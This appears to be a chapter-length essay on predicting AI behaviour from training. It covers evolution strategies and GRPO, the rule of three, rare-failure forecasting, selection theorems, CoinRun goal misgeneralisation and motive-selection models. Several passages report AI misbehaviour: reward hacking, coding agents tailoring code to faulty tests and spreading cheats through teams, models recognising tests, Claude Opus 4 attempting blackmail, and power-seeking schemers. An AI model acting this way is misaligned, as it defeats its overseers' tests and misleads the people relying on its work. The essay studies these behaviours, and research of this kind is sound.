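Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies can train networks with billions of weights, which had seemed impractical, using only 30 copies of the model at a time. Each copy gets its own random change to every weight, answers the training questions, and receives a total reward. The method then averages the random changes, counting each one positively if it led to an above-average reward and negatively otherwise, and adds a small multiple of the result to the original model. None of the copies survives, so this is only loosely like natural selection, but it shows what happens when training scores whole models and calculates no gradients.

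Evolution strategies are usually compared with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a gradient step makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models. They raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.

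Later experiments found that evolution strategies had a much smaller advantage over GRPO, or that GRPO did better. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reported that GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons. On the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same puzzle, GRPO scored 14.8% at best in the earlier study and 56.4% in theirs. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from how the earlier researchers set up GRPO. Hoy and colleagues got 75.1% with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO on a newer model.

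Qiu and colleagues also found a difference in reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour, without checking that the answers were right. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. They saw no such hacking with evolution strategies at similar rewards, even without a penalty.

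They suggest two reasons. GRPO makes a random choice at every word, which gives the model many chances to find a hack that training then reinforces. Evolution strategies increase the average reward of a group of slightly altered models, so a hack that fails when the weights change a little earns less. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but averaging wouldn't protect against a hack that survives small changes to the weights. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one model, one simple reward and four runs per setting. The follow-up studies looked at accuracy, forgetting and variety, and didn't test the hacking result again.

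There is better evidence that the two methods change a model's weights very differently. After training on Countdown, Hoy and colleagues' evolved model was 87 times as far from its starting weights as the GRPO model, and the two had moved in almost unrelated directions. They argue that most directions have no effect on the reward, so the evolved model drifts along them at random. For a pure random walk, the squared distance should be about α²Td/N, where α is the step size, T is the number of steps, d is the number of weights and N is the population size. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, d of about 4 billion, N = 30), the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3.

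Researchers disagree about whether the drift does harm. Abdi and colleagues tracked one model's score on an older skill while it learned Countdown. Under evolution strategies, the score fell by about 10% from its best and kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off. Under GRPO, it stayed steady. When Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row, general knowledge scores fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO, but evolution strategies did better on following instructions. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that untrained skills mostly survived despite the drift, and attributed the earlier forgetting to too small a training set.

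Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. GRPO raised its success rate on a single attempt from 77.7% to 84.7%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right from 98.1% to 96.4%. Evolution strategies reached 81.6% on a single attempt and 97.9% over 32. The largest gap between the methods over 32 attempts came on a multiple-choice test, where merely varying the answer helps, so it may be weak evidence about reasoning. We would still expect a loss of variety if training favours whichever successful approach the model already used most, as it favours A over B in the softmax example, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the cause.

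### Which differences could change a forecast

In the cases that Whitelam and colleagues cover, calculating slopes and finding them by trial and error lead in the same direction on average, so the difference may matter little. How a process treats rare behaviour could matter a great deal. Suppose a coding model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and in the other 1% uses a trick that the grader scores slightly higher. The trick eventually takes over in both idealised models, the replicator equation and plain gradient ascent on the logits. Halfway through the time it takes to reach half of all attempts, its share is about 9% under the replicator equation but only about 2% under gradient ascent, however small its advantage in score. A developer who checked at that point under gradient ascent and expected steady percentage growth would badly underestimate how fast the trick would spread. GRPO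 divides rewards by their spread within each group, which increases the weight of rare successes, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

When two behaviours score equally well, the useful evidence is how often the model showed each before reinforcement learning began. A developer can estimate this by sampling from the model, but sampling on the training tasks won't show how the behaviours differ elsewhere.

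The training method also affects how much a forecaster can assume about behaviour that nobody scored. Hoy and colleagues trained models on one of four tasks and measured how much their outputs changed on the other three. The ratio of change on the other tasks to change on the trained task averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO, though it varied so much between runs that the averages are only a rough guide. For animals that learn, a forecaster must also predict what an individual with a given genome will learn in its own surroundings, and a change in those surroundings can alter its behaviour without changing its genes.

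## What training results guarantee in familiar situations

The most reliable way to predict a model's behaviour is to test it on fresh cases drawn at random from the situations in which it will be used, and count the failures. If the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution, the failure rate in the tests is a good guide to the failure rate in use. This is true however training produced the model, whatever policy it learned, and whatever its goal is, if it has one.

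### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. To find the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance, we solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This upper limit is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. They state the rule for n above 30.

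After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 100,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.1%. The developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in 100 million. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

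The 95% attached to the limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible high rates were beforehand.

### How the guarantee fails

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, points out that the rule needs independent events with a constant probability. Developers can break these conditions without noticing, for example by using the same tests to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that each fail in 0.1% of cases, and plans to release one that passes all 3,000 tests. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will, even though none is better than the others.

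The tests have then become part of the selection criterion. If the developer fixed the 20 versions in advance, dividing the 5% by 20 again gives a valid limit, about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to its failures, the number of versions to count is hard to know. Keeping some tests back for the final version and using them only once is safer.

Conditions can also change between testing and use. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. When working alone, 7% of agents based on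 the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated.

Vaid then put the same model in teams with a shared file, which showed each teammate's last submission and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer who had tested only lone agents would have measured their failure rate accurately but could not have used it to predict the failure rate in teams.

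A much smaller change also had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even with no teammate's work to copy. In another experiment, an AI reviewer marked nearly every cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat influences agents partly by indicating that cheating is allowed and partly by showing them how to pass the test.

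Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. With one in the record, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a forecaster who knew that agents would work in teams would still have needed to test each model in a team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would spread in ordinary work.

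Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because failures spread this way, the agents are not independent test cases, and 256 in one network provide much less information than 256 working separately.

Agents who share a problem are not independent tests either. On one problem, 30% of agents were cheating by the last round if the honest agents gave no warnings. On another, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 checks, with each agent checked once per round. Someone who had run only the second problem and applied the rule of three would have concluded that at most 0.1% of agents cheat. But for predicting behaviour on other problems, those results are closer to a single test than to 3,055 independent ones.

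Conditions also change if a model can tell a test from real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the word "evaluability" for how far we can trust pre-release test results to hold in deployment. The model's developers compare how often it mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, but warn that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of such awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic, while rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Simulated deployments are therefore a better source of test cases for the rule of three, at least for the kinds of use they imitate.

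### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Even when tests are drawn from the right distribution, ruling out a single expected failure by the rule of three takes about three times as many tests as there will be uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) need fewer tests because they get more information from each one. A language model's responses are partly random, so a query that gets a safe response in one test might still get a dangerous one once in a million attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For one exact response, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the response to occur.

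They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

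For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. If the straight-line trend continues, every tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent. The forecast is then 10^−2 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^−1, or 10%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

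Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each that asked how to make it. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

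This accuracy is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to decide a close case. Most of the forecasts also concerned one exact sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

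*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. If a fraction F of queries are below that level, the chance is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.99% and 10,000 queries, it is about 63%. The forecasts were reliable in a test on 309 questions, each worded in 25 ways. The test used 30% of the resulting queries for estimation and treated the rest as deployment queries. If wordings of the same question appeared in both groups, the test was easier than forecasting for entirely new questions.

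*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training that makes an agent's worst cases easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set for checking it. All these methods extrapolate to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume no distribution shift, and note that people trying to misuse a model may change their queries in response to what it does.

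### Selection theorems

Tests show how often a system succeeds, but they don't show what inside the system makes it succeed. In 2021, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a programme of research on selection theorems. These are results about what kinds of agents a selection process, such as evolution, machine learning or economic competition, will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth wanted to know what sort of thing an agent's goals are, what sort of world model it has, and how the two fit together.

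Coherence theorems are an early example. Under certain assumptions, they show that if an agent's choices don't maximise the expected value of any single quantity, some other strategy would do at least as well in every outcome and better in some. *Selection Theorems*, a collection of posts on the subject, includes a variant for agents with internal state, whose choices may have to balance several quantities instead of one. Neither result is directly about selection, so to conclude that selection will remove the worse strategy, we also have to assume that the better one arises and has no offsetting disadvantage.

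Other theorems show what an agent must have learned if it performs well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. They assume that its decisions stay close to optimal after any of a large set of changes to the environment, as long as it knows which change has occurred. They prove that we could use these decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment, which describes what affects what and how strongly.

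Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. We could work out some of what she knows by asking about mixtures of cases. Suppose she prefers drug A for patients who have had the treatment and drug B for those who haven't. We ask what she would prescribe if the probability that a patient had received the treatment were q, and raise q until she switches from B to A. If she switches at 0.25, A's advantage for treated patients must be three times B's advantage for untreated ones. The proof uses many switching points like this to recover the whole model.

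When the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem covers almost all environments of the kind it describes, but it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, a demanding condition for any real system. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned less.

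Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, for every such goal. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most:

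√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is again to find a switching point. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot has to press a red or blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A capable robot will press blue when k is low and red when k is high, and will switch near k = 70. With two steps for each push and one for the button, n is 201. If δ is 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.05.

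The result doesn't apply to goals that concern only the next step, because Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that pursues such goals perfectly needn't have a model of the environment. They also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the models recovered from the agents. Those models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

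Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that do, provided δ is below one half. An agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The paper also covers environments the agent can't fully observe. The goals there still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it.

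In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that an agent performs well on average over a stated range of goals, rather than on every goal. If one option would succeed 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that falls 10% short of the best possible success rate must choose the worse option 15% of the time. Developers can check an average by testing a random sample of goals from the range, which is much easier than checking every goal. But as with the rule of three, the conclusion depends on what they sampled. Nayebi stresses that good performance doesn't require an agent to represent distinctions that no goal tests.

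### Why a world model doesn't reveal a goal

Selection theorems can support predictions about new situations. For example, if a robot has learned how often a door opens, we can expect it to be able to use that knowledge in tasks it has never practised. But Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof also treats the goal as an input. The experimenter tells the robot what to achieve, observes which button it presses, and uses the theorem to derive a model of the door. This procedure doesn't show what the robot would do if nobody gave it a goal, or if it stopped following the goals it received.

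An accurate model is also useful for almost any goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model of an environment is enough to find good decisions for any objective defined over the things it describes. For example, an ambulance driver and a getaway driver both need to know the streets. If we find that a system has an accurate model, we should therefore raise our estimate of what it could achieve, but we learn little about what it would try to achieve.

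Inferring an agent's goal is a separate problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers use the agent's behaviour and a model of its environment to find the reward that the behaviour would maximise. Richens and colleagues note that this can fully determine the reward only if we know the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments, since different goals can lead to the same choices in any single environment.

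## Why the same training results fit many different goals

Several goals or policies can fit the same training behaviour equally well, a condition called underdetermination. It can leave open both which policy training will produce and what an observer can infer about the finished system. If two policies earn the same reward, something other than the reward has to determine which one a network learns. If that factor favours the same policy every time, the outcome is predictable in principle, but an observer with only the training record still couldn't tell which policy the network learned. If chance determines the outcome, the observer could find out by testing the finished system in situations where the policies differ.

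### What an observer can infer from CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward comes from a coin at the far right.

If an observer watches an agent collect the coin in a thousand levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, she can be fairly confident, by the rule of three, that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such levels. But she learns nothing about whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right, because both goals predict the same moves. The likelihood ratio between the two goals is 1, and it would stay 1 after another million levels, even ones held back from training, as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

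She would learn far more from 20 levels in which the agent starts in the middle and the coin is to its left. Suppose an agent makes the move that serves its goal 95% of the time and the opposite move the other 5%. An agent whose goal is the coin is then 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as likely to go left in one level as an agent whose goal is to go right. If the agent goes left in all 20 levels, the ratio is 19^20, or about 4 × 10^25.

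That number is right only if the agent's mistakes are independent between levels and equally common whichever goal it has, and if its goal stays the same throughout. If it went left every time because the new starting position confused it, the 20 moves would be more like one observation than 20. The ratio also compares only two goals. An agent that goes after anything round and yellow would have made the same moves. To rule that out, the observer would need levels containing another round, yellow object. In practice, the chance that she has overlooked something like this limits her confidence much more than the 5% error rate does.

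### What CoinRun agents learned

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was the same with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. The training criterion didn't distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, but training consistently produced the second goal, which the researchers hadn't intended.

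In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new setting but scores badly because it seems to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or does nothing sensible has a capability failure instead. To show that the two can be told apart, researchers generated example paths in a small grid world. They compared each path's probability under two hypotheses, that the agent was heading for a particular square and that it was just reacting to the cell in front of it. A path to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the first hypothesis. They put the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal at about 7% when it wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route.

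Counting coins can be a misleading way to tell whether an agent seeks them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with similar training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, though it didn't seek the coin out. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Other goals besides "go right" also fit the agent's behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, and "go to the wall" would also fit. Langosco and colleagues tested the second possibility by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had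 learned different proxies.

When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the moved coin much more often. Going right misses some of those coins, so it no longer scores as well as going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. But such small changes aren't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

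### A language model with two policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which they knew beforehand which policies would compete. They started from Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question came with a label, either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels.

Supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 transcripts taught the model two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Every response starts with the name of the policy in use. After fine-tuning, the model used each policy about half the time, and its accuracy was about 0.40 under either label.

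The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions, all under label A, and rewarded only correct answers. Averaged over five runs, accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Accuracy under B fell from 0.40 to 0 because the model now responded almost every time as Alice, who refuses under B. When they trained on B instead, the model mostly responded as Bob, and accuracy under A fell to 0.

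The questions were identical, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. The reward didn't favour refusing under B either, because this stage of training never included label B. A policy of answering under both labels would have earned as much reward as Alice did, so someone who saw only the rewards could not have told the two apart. But fine-tuning had given the model only Alice and Bob, and Alice took over because it scored better under A, as Proposition 2.1 predicts for an idealised mixture.

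If Alice's share roughly doubled, accuracy under A should have doubled too, but it didn't. Barzdukas and colleagues traced this to their testing method, which always took the model's most probable next word and so exaggerated small imbalances between the policies. In preliminary tests that sampled words at random, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The same thing happened in three other models. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% under the other. It also happened without labels, when Alice answered only science questions and Bob answered only questions from a reading test. Reinforcement learning on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to 0%.

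In another version, the policies had no names and differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. The policy that reasoned in Chinese answered only under B. Training on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under A from 40% to 95% and cut accuracy under A from 55% to 11%, although the reward never depended on the language.

Another experiment used years as labels, with policies that refused any question dated after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 and then on questions from 2026 moved the model's cutoff forward each time, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. If real models behaved like this, a developer who kept retraining on recent tasks would fix past failures without preventing new ones.

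The main limitation is that the researchers built the policies in beforehand. For example, none of the year policies answered questions from 2027, so selecting among them could not have produced a model that did. The experiments show that rewarding correct answers in one setting can make a model stop giving them in another, but not how often ordinary training creates policies like these. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their settings as small and synthetic.

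### How much depends on chance

Sometimes the random seed determines which policy a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all began from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples similar to the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

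The researchers then used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first doesn't imply the second, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the runs that used grammar and the runs that matched words were in separate basins of the loss landscape.

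Other errors hardly varied between runs. When the first sentence was in the passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no run scored above 4% at recognising that this doesn't imply the senators helped the managers. Testing a single run would have been enough to predict how the other 99 would do on passives, but not how they would do when the subject and object were swapped.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images was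 a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Even when runs agree, they may have learned the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so we would expect every run to learn to use them. The CoinRun agents also agreed with one another while ignoring the coin.

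More recent models still vary in this way. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo2 on 128 examples of a sentence task like McCoy's. Over three runs, it scored 98.0% (±0.1 points) on the familiar kind of test. On two other tests of the same skill, it scored 84.1% and 60.7%, with spreads of 5 to 6 points. On a third, the spread was only 0.9 points. They also tracked scores on seven such tests during training and removed the part of each score that the familiar test predicted. When a model did better than expected on one test, it could do better or worse than expected on another, depending on the model. A good result under one distribution shift is therefore only weak evidence of how a model will do under another.

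For the same reason, choosing the best of several runs may not help. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often researchers could prove that small changes to an image would leave a network's answer unchanged. For networks that read handwritten digits, scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.966 across random seeds, so seeds that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other. The correlation was as low as 0.311 for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost.

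In pretraining, the random seed may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds grew apart early in training and later became more alike again, while smaller models never became more alike again. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of a grammatical test and a training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.16.

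### When inductive bias settles the question

Any finite set of observations fits endlessly many rules, so underdetermination affects all learners, not only neural networks. Every sunrise so far is consistent with the sun rising every day, and also with it rising every day until next Tuesday and then stopping. People still make good predictions because they have an inductive bias towards rules like the first. McCoy and colleagues note that children who hear very different sentences still tend to arrive at similar grammars.

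A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, its starting weights, the training method and, when developers fine-tune a model, what it learned in pretraining. Someone who expects training to work well can therefore accept that many goals fit the training results but argue that this rarely matters, because the bias usually leads training to the ordinary one.

This reply is compatible with a theorem that may seem to refute it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. Its developers can check what it says about rainfall, but not what it says about sunshine. They want it to report what it believes, but it would earn the same reward by giving the answers its evaluators would judge true. The paper proves that no training method whose feedback depends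 only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. But such a method could still work nearly every time if the inductive bias favoured honesty strongly enough.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the known cases of goal misgeneralisation are far too mild to support fears of catastrophe, and that many depend on very simple systems. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, though half were useless. The 2026 paper points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. That is a good reason to expect language models to make less crude errors, since a model that understands what people want can more easily learn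 to pursue it. But understanding isn't enough to prevent bad behaviour, since Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in tests even though it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

To show that inductive bias resolves the ambiguity well, researchers would have to predict, before testing, which of several equally good solutions training will reach. The predictions would have to hold in new training runs and in situations unlike those used to develop the method. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends a related test, in which developers evaluate models on proxies left out of training as well as on new examples of the proxies used in it. A proxy here is any measurable stand-in for what developers really want, such as imitating human drivers when the aim is good driving. For instance, a developer could train a car on imitation and passenger comfort, then measure how it handles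 emergencies. Success would be evidence that the car had learned something closer to the real aim than either training proxy.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to making such predictions. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairings. Training didn't require an agent's choices across these pairings to be consistent, but they mostly were. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and in 89.7% of the remaining pairings the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of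 training persisted after the second.

Brown and Young predict these preferences from the training history. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of some features faster than others. Suppose an agent starts with no preferences and shape is twice as salient as colour. Training raises each feature's value in proportion to the square of its salience, so shape gains four times as much value as colour. After training on a red cross, a black cross has four fifths of the red cross's value and a red ring has one fifth, so the agent will tend to choose the black cross. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. When they fitted these numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the model also predicted the preferences of agents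 with two.

These results come from one network design and one kind of maze, with a single seed for each agent. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in a similar experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour instead of shape. Both teams used the same general type of network and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so a forecaster can't safely assume that similar systems share an inductive bias.

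## Predicting motives from what training favours

Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences partly because the mazes contained only a few colours and shapes. A language model that writes software could have a much wider range of motives, and forecasters usually start by asking which of them training would have favoured. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) turns this question into a method. It predicts that an AI will end up with motives that lead it to behave in ways that reinforce those motives.

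### From actions to influence

The method starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern is influential if removing it would greatly change the AI's actions in many situations. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever the AI believes will lead to some outcome. That outcome could be long-term power or just a closing bracket after every opening one.

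The next step is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Mallen and Shlegeris draw one for a coding agent. The agent's actions affect how many tests its program passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like the work. The reward is the sum of the two. A higher reward strengthens the patterns behind the actions, so those patterns have more influence once the company deploys the agent. More arrows lead from that influence to what the agent could do with it, such as gain power.

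We can predict how well a pattern will do by working out which actions it would choose and tracing how those actions affect its influence in deployment. For motivations, there is a shortcut. If a capable agent wants something, we can expect it to get more of it, and if it does so by earning high reward, the motivation will also gain influence. In general, training favours seeking anything that correlates with being selected.

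The connection between what an agent wants and the reward that training uses has to hold even when the agent looks for other ways to get what it wants, though. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training favours this motive if the agent can raise the number only by passing tests. But if the agent can edit the file, it can raise the number without changing the reward that training uses, so the edit does nothing to reinforce the motive.

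Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each. One test is faulty and counts only a wrong answer as correct. The reward model adds three points for a plain, accurate summary of the work and five for a flattering one.

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task properly and report it accurately | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| To pass every test | 10 | 3 | 13 |
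| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Long-term power, which it expects to gain by scoring well now | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| To pass every test and to please the reader | 10 | 5 | 15 |

### Motives that tie for the highest reward

The last three rows are examples of what Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. All three would behave the same way in this task but could behave very differently after training.

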